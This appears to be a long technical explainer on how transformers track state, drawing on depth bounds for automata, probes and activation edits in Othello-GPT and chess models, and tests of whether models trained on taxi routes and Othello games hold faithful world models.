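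For solvable automata, which include the light switch and the three cups, the depth provably need not grow with the sequence length T. The proof relies on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which breaks automata down into simpler ones, somewhat as integers break down into primes. The parts of a solvable automaton are counters that wrap around and memory units that later writes can overwrite. One transformer layer can simulate either kind. For a counter, attention spreads evenly over the earlier positions to get a total, and the feedforward step converts the total into a remainder. For a memory unit, attention picks out the most recent write.

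For sequences of moderate length, a scan may need fewer layers than the general constant-depth construction for solvable automata. The guaranteed depth of that construction is of order |Q|² log |Q|, where |Q| is the number of states. For five states this is about 58 before multiplying by an unknown constant, while a scan of 100 updates takes seven rounds. Particular automata, however, have much better solutions than the general construction.

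In one state-tracking task, a walker moves along a line of squares with a wall at each end. A network can work out the walker's position by finding the last time it was at a wall and adding up the moves left and right since then. Adding up all the moves from the start can give the wrong position, because a move into a wall has no effect. Liu and colleagues show that a transformer with an added max-pooling operation can do this task in two layers, however long the line and the sequence are. In a network trained on the task, they also found attention heads that detect the two walls.

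Because of Barrington's theorem, logarithmic depth is the best that theorists expect for non-solvable automata such as the five cups.

### What the learned shortcuts miss

Liu and colleagues tested whether transformers learn shortcuts in training. They trained GPT-2-style networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. Each network was trained on at most a million sequences, far too few to memorise the task. For every automaton, including S5 and A5, some network got more than 99% accuracy on new sequences from the same distribution. Groups in which order matters required deeper networks. However, these figures are for the best of 20 training runs, and training was unstable, with accuracy falling in some runs as training continued.

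In training, the light switch flipped at each step with probability one half. The networks became much less accurate as the researchers moved that probability away from one half, and they did worst on sequences with unusual numbers of flips. One would expect this of a network that counts the flips and then uses a learned rule to decide whether the count is odd. When the probability is one half, fewer than one in a million 100-step sequences have 75 or more flips, so training gives such a network almost no chance to learn that 81 is odd. A network that changed its state at each flip would not need to know the count.

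Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences, partly because the network had not been trained on the later position numbers. Randomly shifting the positions during training improved the results but did not make them perfect. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, remained perfect in these tests. So did a transformer trained to write out each state and to favour recent text, though writing out the states gave it external memory.

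Training also became harder when the network received less feedback. Transformers could still learn when they saw only part of each state, and one trained on S5 to predict only the first object's position reached 99.6%. But when the researchers revealed the full state at only a few positions, transformers often failed to learn S5, while the LSTM succeeded throughout. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, found a similar difference using traces of running code, where variables change and occasional print statements reveal their values. Transformers failed to learn this version of permutation tracking, but linear recurrent networks with sufficiently expressive updates learned it.

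So the two meanings of "shortcut" are connected. Counting flips and taking the remainder is exact, but a network that has learned the remainder only for common counts has also picked up a misleading pattern from its training data.

### How many layers a given length takes

The networks in Liu and colleagues' proof have different weights for each sequence length, and they lack the residual connections that carry information past each layer in ordinary transformers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) removes both restrictions by using a *looped* transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly. A block of eight layers, repeated ⌈log2 n⌉ times and followed by nine more layers, can recognise any regular language on strings of length n. Regular languages are those that a finite automaton can recognise, so they include the S5 word problem. The number of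 repetitions grows with n, so the looped network does not have fixed depth, but its weights stay the same for all lengths.

Much of the work in each block goes into finding which positions to combine in the current round. If each layer can have its own weights, the designer can build this information in, and the total falls to

4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 layers.

The formula also gives a length that a fixed-depth network can handle. Six rounds take 29 layers and seven take 33, so a 32-layer transformer can fit six rounds and follow about 64 updates. Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 for this depth in their introduction, but they don't round down to a whole number of rounds. The general bound they prove, 2^((d−9)/4) + 1 for d layers, is lower, at 54. An 80-layer transformer can fit 18 rounds and follow about 260,000 updates. Some transformer of each depth can handle these lengths, and a better construction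 might handle longer ones with the same number of layers.

To see how depth affects trained networks, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million A5 sequences of up to 1,024 elements. For each depth they took the best model and recorded the last position at which its accuracy was at least 95%. The results fit the line

d = 4.8 log2 n − 15.8,

with r² = 0.93. According to this line, 6 layers are enough for about 23 elements and 24 layers for about 310. Doubling the length takes almost five more layers, close to the four in the construction. At length 100 the trained networks needed only about 16 layers, compared with 33 in the construction.

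Making the network wider helped far less. In six-layer networks, each doubling of the width added about seven elements to the sequence length they could handle. If that trend continued, reaching 300 elements would take vectors with more than 2^47 entries. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a fixed-depth network stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input length.

The same doubling appears in Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*. They consider stories like this one: an apple is in box A, someone moves the contents of A to B, puts a book in A, and then moves the contents of B to A. To work out what is in box A, a reader has to trace each state back to earlier ones. Fagnou and colleagues prove that if the longest chain of dependencies has n steps, a transformer needs at least

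⌈log2(n + 1)⌉ attention layers.

Mozer and colleagues give this bound as log n + 1, which is the same number once you round the logarithm down.

The proof assumes that a layer can connect two states only if one depends directly on the other or earlier layers have already linked the chain between them. This assumption is reasonable for following references but does not hold for every world. For 15 flips of a light switch, the bound would require four layers, but one is enough because it can count the flips. The bound therefore describes how quickly attention can follow a chain when the network cannot count instead.

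Fagnou and colleagues tested this with sequences of 128 numbers in blocks of eight, where each number after the first block pointed to a position in the block before. The longest chain had 15 jumps, so the bound was four layers. Accuracy was 49.9% with one layer, 77.6% with two, 90.9% with three, 98.5% with four and 100% with five. In a harder test with up to 31 operations on boxes, the bound was five layers, and five-layer networks got the contents of every box right in 97.0% of cases. Four-layer networks did nearly as well, at 94.3%, probably because many of the examples were short. A single modified attention layer that adds up chains of every length solved the first task.

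### The algorithms that language models learn

Existence proofs and accuracy curves don't show what trained networks do internally. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied this for S3 and S5 in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. For each group, they generated one million different sequences of 100 permutations and kept a tenth for analysis. They trained models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families to give the state after every permutation. Most of the detailed analysis used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model already trained on ordinary text.

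The researchers considered four algorithms that such a model might use:

- The *sequential* algorithm applies one permutation per layer, so the state after t permutations appears in layer t.
- The *parallel* algorithm finds the state in a fixed number of layers whatever the length. For S3 it could use the two rounds of counting that track three cups.
- The *associative* algorithm is the scan.
- The *parity-associative* algorithm first works out whether the final rearrangement is even or odd, then uses a scan to find out which of the remaining candidates is right.

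To tell these apart, they trained linear probes on each layer to read the state, or just its parity (whether it is even or odd). They also used *activation patching*. They ran the model on a sequence and then on a copy with a different first permutation, which changes the final state. During the second run, they replaced the activations at the first t positions in one layer with those from the first run. If this restored the original answer, the model was still taking the information about the first permutation from somewhere in those positions; otherwise, the information had already moved further along the sequence.

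| Algorithm | What a state probe should find | What patching should find |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One more position correct with each layer | The stretch needed to restore the answer grows by one position per layer |
| Parallel | All positions correct after a fixed number of layers | Up to that layer, a short stretch is enough; after it, no stretch short of the whole sequence works |
| Associative | The number of correct positions doubles with each layer | The stretch needed doubles with each layer |
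| Parity-associative | The same doubling, but a parity probe is perfect early on | The same doubling, but after the early layers the answer comes only halfway back unless the patch covers the whole sequence |

The halfway result for the parity-associative algorithm is an average of two cases. If the two sequences end in states of the same parity, patching the right stretch restores the answer completely. If the parities differ, the last position has already received the wrong parity, and patching earlier positions can't correct it.

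On both groups, each trained model matched either the associative algorithm or the parity-associative one. Changing only the order of the training data could change which one a model matched. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or the parallel algorithm. They caution that matching an algorithm's signature is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses it, so the real mechanism may be more complicated than any of the four.

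It is not surprising that the transformers don't simulate step by step at this length, since 12 layers could apply only 12 permutations. It is more informative that they don't use the parallel algorithm on S3, because a constant-depth solution exists. The parity-associative models learned its first stage, counting the odd permutations, but then used a scan instead of counting rotations. Like the diagonal SSMs that could express a solution for S3 but did not learn it, these transformers did not learn the constant-depth solution through ordinary training.

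Attention patterns supported the distinction. In the early layers of the parity-associative models, some heads attended mostly to odd permutations, which a network needs to do to count them. On S3, the clearest of these heads favoured odd permutations at about 90% of sequence lengths, while no head in the associative models did so at more than 4%. The associative models instead had tree-like patterns, in which later layers connected positions further and further apart. The trees had redundant and crossing branches, perhaps because the model was computing the answers for many positions at once.

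In parity-associative models trained on S3, the internal vectors for the six states formed a triangular prism. Even states lay in one plane and odd states in a parallel one, and the states formed three clusters, each with one even and one odd state. At around the second layer, a probe gave the correct state a probability of about one third. This is the expected value if the layer encoded only parity, because three of the six states are even and three are odd.

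### Cutoff lengths and the choice of algorithm

The models were almost perfect up to a certain length, usually close to the training length of 100 permutations, and then accuracy fell steeply. Li and colleagues call the point where it drops below 98% the *cutoff length*. In associative models, accuracy on the state and on its parity had the same cutoff. Parity-associative models still got the parity right after they began getting the state wrong, and their cutoffs for the state were generally shorter than those of associative models. Li and colleagues suspect that parity-associative models rely partly on memorised cases to work out the rest of the state.

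Associative models improved on parity and state together and usually converged faster, while parity-associative models learned the parity for all 100 positions before they began to learn the state. When the researchers trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences, all five learned to handle 25 permutations with no clear difference between them. Only the two that became associative could already extend what they had learned to 50 permutations. The other three became parity-associative.

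Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. The researchers could also steer a model toward the parity-associative algorithm by first training it to predict parity, and toward the associative one by first training it on artificial documents in which certain S3 elements tended to occur together. Training first on random sequences made no difference.

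All of these models received the correct state at every position during training. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms for situations described in ordinary language.

### Where the current state appears

In a network that uses a scan, the intermediate layers hold the combined effect of recent updates rather than the current state of the world. At position 100, three rounds of the scan combine updates 93 to 100, and six rounds combine updates 37 to 100. Neither result is enough to determine where the ball is. The network computes the state only in the seventh round, when it includes the first 36 updates. A probe for the state at an earlier layer would fail at position 100 even if the network goes on to answer correctly.

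Li and colleagues' deletion experiments fit this picture. When they zeroed the activations at a stretch of positions just before the last one, the model often still gave the right answer, and the length of the stretch they could delete grew exponentially from layer to layer. The last position had already incorporated those updates, so the activations at the deleted positions were no longer needed.

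The network also computes the state at position 101 without using the finished state at position 100. In the seventh round, it combines updates 38 to 101 with the product stored at position 37, which amounts to the state after 37 updates, so it uses none of the 63 states in between. The state at position 100 takes seven rounds to compute, so position 101 could use it only in a later layer, and doing this at every step would use up the layers one by one. Because the network works out the state afresh at each position, its answer at position 100, right or wrong, does not affect its answer at position 101. In a recurrent network, a mistake at position 100 would carry over.

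A state that appears only in the deeper layers is also available to fewer layers. Mozer and colleagues describe an experiment by Lepori and colleagues on Gemma2-9B, in which the word "bank" was still ambiguous in the lower layers and only the deeper ones represented a meaning that fitted the context. If a story says that Fred took his fishing pole and drove to the bank, the deeper layers can represent that he is at a river. But when the model reads a later question about whether the bank has a cash machine, its lower layers cannot use that information, so it may answer as if Fred had gone to a financial bank.

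## What do probes find inside networks trained on game moves?

Unlike the permutation networks, networks trained on game moves receive only lists of moves during training, not the correct state. Whether a move is legal depends on the whole board, so a network may have to work out the board's state to predict legal moves.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known of these networks is Othello-GPT, from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). It was trained on Othello, which has simpler rules than chess. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then turn over to the player's colour. A player with no such move passes. Every move fills a square, so a game has at most 60 moves,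 but a disc may turn over many times.

Othello-GPT is a transformer with 8 layers, 25 million parameters and internal vectors of 512 numbers. It takes a list of squares, such as D3 or C5, and predicts the next one. It starts with random weights and no information about the rules, the colours of the discs or which squares are neighbours.

Li and colleagues trained one copy of their network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. The first ranked an illegal move highest in 0.01% of positions, compared with 5.17% for the championship copy and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorised games, they removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, from the random training set. The error rate on games the network could not have seen was still only 0.02%. The network may have seen some of the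 positions in those games, since different move orders can lead to the same board, but not the sequences of moves.

The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% in every layer, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network, reduced the error to 1.7%. Training must have put the board into a more accessible form, because the nonlinear probe was wrong about 25% of the time on an untrained network. That network also contains traces of the moves, so a probe able to work out the board from them would have done well there too. The lowest error for the copy trained on championship games was 9.4%.

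### A board of "mine" and "yours"

The linear probes failed because they were trained to predict the wrong property. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

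In Othello, Black and White follow the same rule, and the network uses the same weights to predict moves for both, so the useful distinction is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. To read colours from a network that represents owners, a probe would have to reverse its answer after every move, which a linear function of the owner and the turn cannot do. Nanda and colleagues treat this as a warning about probing in general, because a network may not use the categories that seem natural to a researcher. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a model of the state.

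Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found the same linear code in their own eight-layer network (*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, 2023). The table gives the percentage of squares that probes read correctly after each layer.

| Probe | Source | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, by colour | Li and colleagues | 88.7 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
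| Linear, by owner | Hazineh and colleagues | 90.8 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

The board becomes readable gradually, and most of the improvement is over by the fifth or sixth layer. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, report a similar plateau in Othello-GPT, with an accuracy of 0.994 at layer 5 and almost the same in the two layers above. (They count layers from zero, so their layer 5 is the sixth.)

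These percentages are for single squares. At 99.4% accuracy, the probe gets an average of about 0.4 squares wrong per 64-square board, so it makes at least one mistake on many boards.

### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses the board that the probe decodes, Li and colleagues edited the activations at the last move until the nonlinear probe decoded a different board, for example one with a white disc turned black. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If there were ten legal moves, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Scored against the edited boards, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors and the unedited network averaged 2.68.

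The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. Memorising which moves tend to follow familiar positions would not explain this result.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with simpler edits. They edited a square by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector for that square to the activations in each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

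Both groups edited several layers in succession because a single edit may not last. In an example from Li and colleagues, the next layer restored an edited disc's original colour, and the change persisted only after they repeated the edit in later layers. This would be expected if a transformer computes the state afresh at each position, since its upper layers still have access to unedited information from earlier moves.

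Hazineh and colleagues edited the board representation one layer at a time and found that the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect on the predicted next move, although probes could read the board there almost perfectly. Presumably the network has already used the board information by then. Even a network with one layer and one attention head chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read much of the board from one-layer networks, but editing the board representation did not change the predicted moves to match the edited board. A network with four layers and one head behaved much like the eight-layer network.

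### How Othello-GPT computes the board

Empty squares are the easy part of the board to track, because a square is full once it appears in the move list and attention can gather the list in one step. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could tell empty squares from full ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9% accuracy after it.

Finding who owns each disc is harder. Many attention heads attend only to every other move, so they collect either the current player's moves or the opponent's. Hazineh and colleagues classed nearly all the attention in the third and fourth layers as one of these two kinds. Knowing who placed each disc gives a good first estimate of who owns it now, which may be why probes get about 91% of squares right after one layer. The network then has to correct for discs that have been flipped since.

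Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs the latest move turned over. When they removed this signal for a disc, the predictions changed roughly as they should, with 0.49 errors compared with 1.69 without the edit. The network probably doesn't apply these changes to the board one move at a time, since Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take 60 layers for a full game.

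A 2024 post by Lin and colleagues, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, proposes instead that many neurons each carry out a small rule. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) give one of its examples in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. A neuron in the second layer responds when someone has just played A4 and discs already stand on B4 and C4, and it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because the move may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4 between A4 and D4. But the rule as stated checks only that B4 and C4 are occupied. A4 could be legal because of discs in another direction, in which case B4 and C4 might not turn over, and other neurons would have to correct the result.

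Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict how strongly it would respond. Each tree asked up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in the responses of 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many neurons in the sixth and seventh layers detect patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square followed on a diagonal by an opponent's disc and then one's own.

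When the researchers replaced these neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons instead, accuracy fell sharply. They also tried removing only the neurons for a particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. This lowered the move's probability by 0.057 on average when the move was legal through that pattern and by 0.031 when it was legal through a different one. The contrast was clearer when they excluded squares near the centre, but even then only about a third of the affected moves lost more than nine-tenths of their original probability. So the neurons perform only part of the computation that the trees describe, and other mechanisms perform the rest.

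Late in the game, the network seems to have more than one way to find legal moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Simpler cues may be enough when few empty squares are left and most of them are playable. But editing the internal board after move 30 still changed the predictions, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit, so the network was still using it.

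### How often the rules fail

Cao and colleagues tested more directly how the network updates the board. They took 1,000 positions with a legal move that turned over exactly one disc, and compared that move with another legal move that left the disc alone. The probe's log-odds for who owned the disc differed by about 14 between the two moves, so the odds differed by a factor of around a million. The updating mechanism, whatever it is, usually responds to the right move in the right place.

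To measure how often the network makes illegal moves, the researchers had it play 1,000 games against itself, choosing moves at random according to its own probabilities. The reported probability of an illegal move rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. The formula in the paper's appendix adds up the risk over all moves so far, although the main text presents the result as the chance of an illegal move at that point. Of the 1,000 games, 885 contained no illegal move, which implies an average risk of about 0.2% per move.

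That rate is still higher than Li and colleagues' 0.01%, but their figure counts only the network's top-ranked move, while sampling also picks less likely moves, some of which are illegal. The rise towards the end of the game fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that probes read the board less accurately late in the game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network has trouble computing the late board or has less need for it.

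### Chess, and what the notation gives away

Nanda and colleagues' method had worked poorly on the championship version of Othello-GPT, which raised the possibility that networks learn a board only from millions of random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship set was too small. He trained networks with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in 16 million chess games people had played online. The 8-layer network made legal moves 99.6% of the time, and the 16-layer network 99.8%. In a sample of 100 games, every game had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn.

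Linear probes sorted each square into one of 13 classes, one for a blank square and one for each kind of piece on each side. They were right for 99.1% of squares in the smaller network and 99.6% in the larger one. Probes on untrained networks were right for about 75%, so training improved accuracy less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

Probe accuracy peaked at layer 6 in the smaller network. The larger network, trained on the same game and data, did not reach similar accuracy until layer 12. The layer at which a probe can read the board therefore does not tell us how many layers the task requires, because a deeper network may spread the same computation over more layers.

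Karvonen also removed pieces from the represented board. He picked a piece the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the vector for that piece from the activations. In the larger network, this raised the share of moves that were legal on the altered board from 40.5% to 92.0%. The edits were less clean than in Othello, and removing one pawn could make the others less distinct.

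These networks read standard notation, in which "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3. To find out what stands on f3, a network can mostly look up the last move onto that square, much as it would look up the last value written to a variable. The difficulty is to find out which squares have become empty. "Nf3" does not say where the knight came from, and the notation adds that information only when more than one knight could have made the move. The network has to infer that g1 is now vacant. (Castling, where one entry moves two pieces, is an exception to the simple lookup.)

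Source-target notation writes the same move as "g1f3", which gives the vacated square but not the piece. To work out what stands on f3, a network has to know what stood on g1, which may depend on an earlier move to g1, and so on back to the starting position. Fagnou and colleagues' bound applies to such chains if the network has no other shortcut, and the hard chess sequences Merrill and colleagues constructed depend on them.

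In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer transformer on 200,000 games in source-target notation. This notation let them test the network without a probe, by giving it 51 to 100 moves and the source square of the next move, then checking whether the target square it predicted was legal. The prediction was legal 97.7% of the time when the source square held the piece that had actually moved next, and 91.9% when it held another piece that could have moved.

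Adding the name of the piece to every move raised these figures slightly, to 98.2% and 95.2%. With only 15,000 training games, the names helped much more, raising the first figure from 74.0% to 87.0% and the second from 65.5% to 78.8%. But a network trained with piece names in some games' moves, and tested on histories without them, did about as well, at 88.4% and 80.4%. So here the names seem to help mainly by teaching the network to track pieces, rather than by removing the need to track them.

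The network trained with occasional names on the large set could also locate a type of piece when prompted. Given the letter for a knight, it output the square of a knight that could move. It was correct every time for the type of piece that moved next, and 99.6% of the time for other types. Transformers can therefore track pieces through ordinary games without the help of standard notation, but they need the game history. Restricting attention in each layer to the last 50 tokens, or 25 moves, lowered the legal-move rate from 97.7% to 95.8% with the large training set, and from 92.9% to 86.0% with 50,000 training games.

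An LSTM, which has to carry everything forward in its hidden state, reached 93.4% with the large training set and 73.8% with the medium one. Its advantage on long sequences of permutations did not help here. The researchers probed only transformers for Othello and chess boards, so the probe results do not automatically apply to SSMs such as Mamba.

### How sixty moves can fit into eight layers

These results are consistent with the depth limit, which concerns sequences of unlimited length. An Othello game ends within 60 moves. Chess games can be longer, but Karvonen's networks read at most 1,023 characters, enough for roughly 100 moves by each player. Toshniwal and colleagues excluded games of more than 150 moves.

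It is still unclear how Othello-GPT handles 60 updates in 8 layers. A scan would take six rounds, which would fit if each round took one layer. The arguments below for and against a scan are based on the rules of the game, not on experiments.

A scan has to combine neighbouring updates before the state they apply to has been computed. This is easy with cups, because five digits can describe the effect of any series of swaps. An Othello move has no such fixed effect. Playing D3 may turn over one disc or several, depending on the discs along its lines, so the update is a map from boards to boards. The rules describe this map briefly for a single move. For two successive moves, the combined map must also describe how the discs that the second move turns over depend on those that the first turned over, for every possible starting board. The description gets longer with each round of combining.

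Liu and colleagues' general construction applies to Othello because the game has finitely many boards, but it needs vectors whose length is proportional to the number of states. Each of the 64 squares can be black, white or empty, which gives 3^64, or about 10^30, arrangements. Legal play reaches only some of these, but still far more than Othello-GPT's 512-entry vectors could accommodate. A literal scan over whole-board maps is therefore implausible, though a network could approximately combine some short runs of moves.

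The rules also allow an easier approach, because a disc belongs to whoever last placed it or turned it over. Each square is therefore like a variable that later moves overwrite, and attention can find the latest write in one step. But whether a move wrote to a given square depends on the board at the time. A network could start with a rough estimate of the board after every move, use these estimates to work out which discs each move turned over, and use that to improve the estimates. It could do this for all positions at once, with each layer correcting some of the remaining errors.

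The layer profile fits this approach better than it fits a plain scan. After three rounds, a scan would have the complete state only for the first eight moves, yet linear probes already read 97.1% of squares correctly after three layers, averaged over the game. Nanda and colleagues also describe the network as refining its board from layer to layer. The average doesn't rule out a scan, because a partly finished scan might leave enough information to guess later boards well. The patching experiments that Li, Guo and Andreas used on permutations would be a better test. If the network does work by refinement, it should have the most trouble with games that contain a long series of flips, each dependent on the one before.

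### One update procedure or many rules?

A sceptic can accept all the probe results and still doubt that Othello-GPT has learned how the game works. On this view, the network has many local rules that are right in common situations and offset one another's errors. Their combined output looks like a board, but no part of the network contains a general procedure for updating it. Such a network could do very well on random games and fail in positions its rules do not cover.

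Local rules are not necessarily a defect, though. Once the board is known, a move is legal if it completes at least one of 960 patterns, each defined by a starting square (one of the 60 playable squares), a direction and a number of trapped discs. One neuron can check one pattern, and each layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons, so a layer could contain a complete and exact set of rules for legal moves. An ordinary Othello program checks the same patterns. The sceptic's case is stronger for the earlier layers, where the network has to work out which discs past moves turned over. In those layers, the rule about A4 seems to be only an approximation, and Singh and colleagues' trees explain fewer of the neurons.

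Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, address another doubt, that the board might be an artefact of the probes. They trained seven language models of different designs and sizes, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on Othello games. With the full set of random games, every model's error rate for the next move was below 0.1%. They then looked for a linear map from one model's internal vectors to another's, rather than probing for the board. They report that the models' board features are highly similar, and that matching without paired examples reached up to 99% accuracy.

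This makes it less likely that the board representation is peculiar to one network or one kind of probe. It is weaker evidence about how the models compute the board, since all seven could have learned similar sets of local rules. The vectors also came from the final layer, where all the models trained on random games have to produce nearly the same output, with equal probabilities for all legal moves, so some similarity would arise however they computed it. When Yuan and Søgaard had the models generate two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, although one more move should make little difference to a network that updates the board reliably.

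The two accounts may both be partly right. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that mechanisms for tracking the world can exist alongside simple heuristics in the same model, and that researchers should ask which one handles a given task. Late Othello positions seem to be an example, because the network often computes the legal moves before the board state but still responds when someone edits its representation of the board. Probes and edits examine one history at a time, while Vafa and colleagues' tests check whether the network treats two histories as equivalent when they lead to the same board.

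## Does a readable board mean the network has a faithful model of the game?

A faithful model of the game must be right for every legal history, so reading the board correctly on a sample of histories doesn't show that a network has one. Because the network may handle one sequence of moves to a position well and another badly, Vafa and colleagues test histories in pairs.

### Testing pairs of histories

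A walker starts on square 1 of a line of five squares and steps left (L) or right (R). Stepping past either end is illegal. The histories R and RRL both lead to square 2, so a network that has learned this world should accept the same continuations after both. If it accepts RRR after one and rejects it after the other, it is treating square 2 as two different states.

The histories R and RR lead to squares 2 and 3. L and R are both legal from either square, so looking one step ahead can't distinguish them. But the sequences LL, LRLL and RLLL are legal from square 3 and illegal from square 2. Each ends at the first move that is legal from one square but not the other. Vafa and colleagues call the set of all such continuations the *Myhill–Nerode boundary*, after a 1950s theorem about finite automata.

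They count a continuation as accepted if the network gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%, and they calculate three scores:

- *Compression precision* applies to two histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary is empty, so a pair scores 0 if the researchers find any continuation that the network accepts after one history but not the other, and 1 if they find none.
- *Distinction recall* applies to two histories that lead to different states. It is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.
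- *Distinction precision* is the share of the network's own boundary that really is legal from the first state and illegal from the second.

Suppose a network accepts LL after RR but not after R, and accepts LRLL and RLLL after both. It then makes one of the three real distinctions between these histories that involve continuations of up to four steps, so its recall is one third. If it also wrongly rejects the continuation RR after the history R, only one of the two distinctions it makes is real, so its precision is one half. The Connect-4 model that picks columns at random has a recall of 0, although nearly all its moves are legal.

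### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin and a destination, followed by compass directions, one per street. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

One network was trained on 2.9 million shortest paths, and another on 31 million from maps whose street lengths were altered to imitate traffic. A third was trained on 91 million random walks. All three did very well on the usual tests. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and the first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

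| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network could tell different states apart almost perfectly, but it also treated half of the pairs with matching states as different. When the researchers looked only one turn ahead, it passed the compression test every time, so the disagreements appeared in longer continuations.

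Compression precision is a strict measure. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair, and a pair failed if even one turn had too low a probability. A network could therefore get a low score while making similar predictions most of the time.

A second experiment shows that the failures matter in practice. As each network gave directions, the researchers sometimes replaced its chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the shortest-path network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, it fell to 8%. The training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so at the 1% rate roughly two thirds of routes would have had no detour. A single detour must usually have been enough to make the route invalid. The random-walk network still gave valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were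 replaced, and 74% of the time when three quarters were.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. To make the routes fit, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. They then drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate. This map was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the network's errors were not just occasional random deviations from a correct map.

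### Random and championship games of Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained, one on random legal games and one on championship games. The last four rows show the share of games that stayed legal when Vafa's team replaced some of the network's moves with random legal ones.

| | Championship games | Random games |
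|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, no moves replaced | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, 1% replaced | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Legal games, 10% replaced | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Legal games, 50% replaced | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Both networks played only legal games when their moves were left unchanged. When moves were replaced with other legal ones, the championship network no longer played legal games reliably. The other network kept at least 96% of its games legal, even when the replacement was the legal move it ranked lowest.

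The championship copy's compression score of zero may be partly unfair. Two move orders that lead to the same board can suggest different kinds of player, and a good predictor of human moves should account for that. (Karvonen's chess networks did represent the players' skill.) So a move might be above the 1% threshold after one order and below it after the other. But the replacement test requires only legal moves, so this objection does not apply to the copy's failure there.

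To find matching pairs, the researchers took boards that at least two of 1,000 simulated games had reached, and most such coincidences occur in the opening. The random-game copy's score of 0.98 is therefore little evidence about late positions, where Cao and colleagues found a higher risk of illegal moves.

The random-game copy had also trained on far more games, so the results could differ because of the kind of game, the number of games or both.

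### Opponents that look for illegal moves

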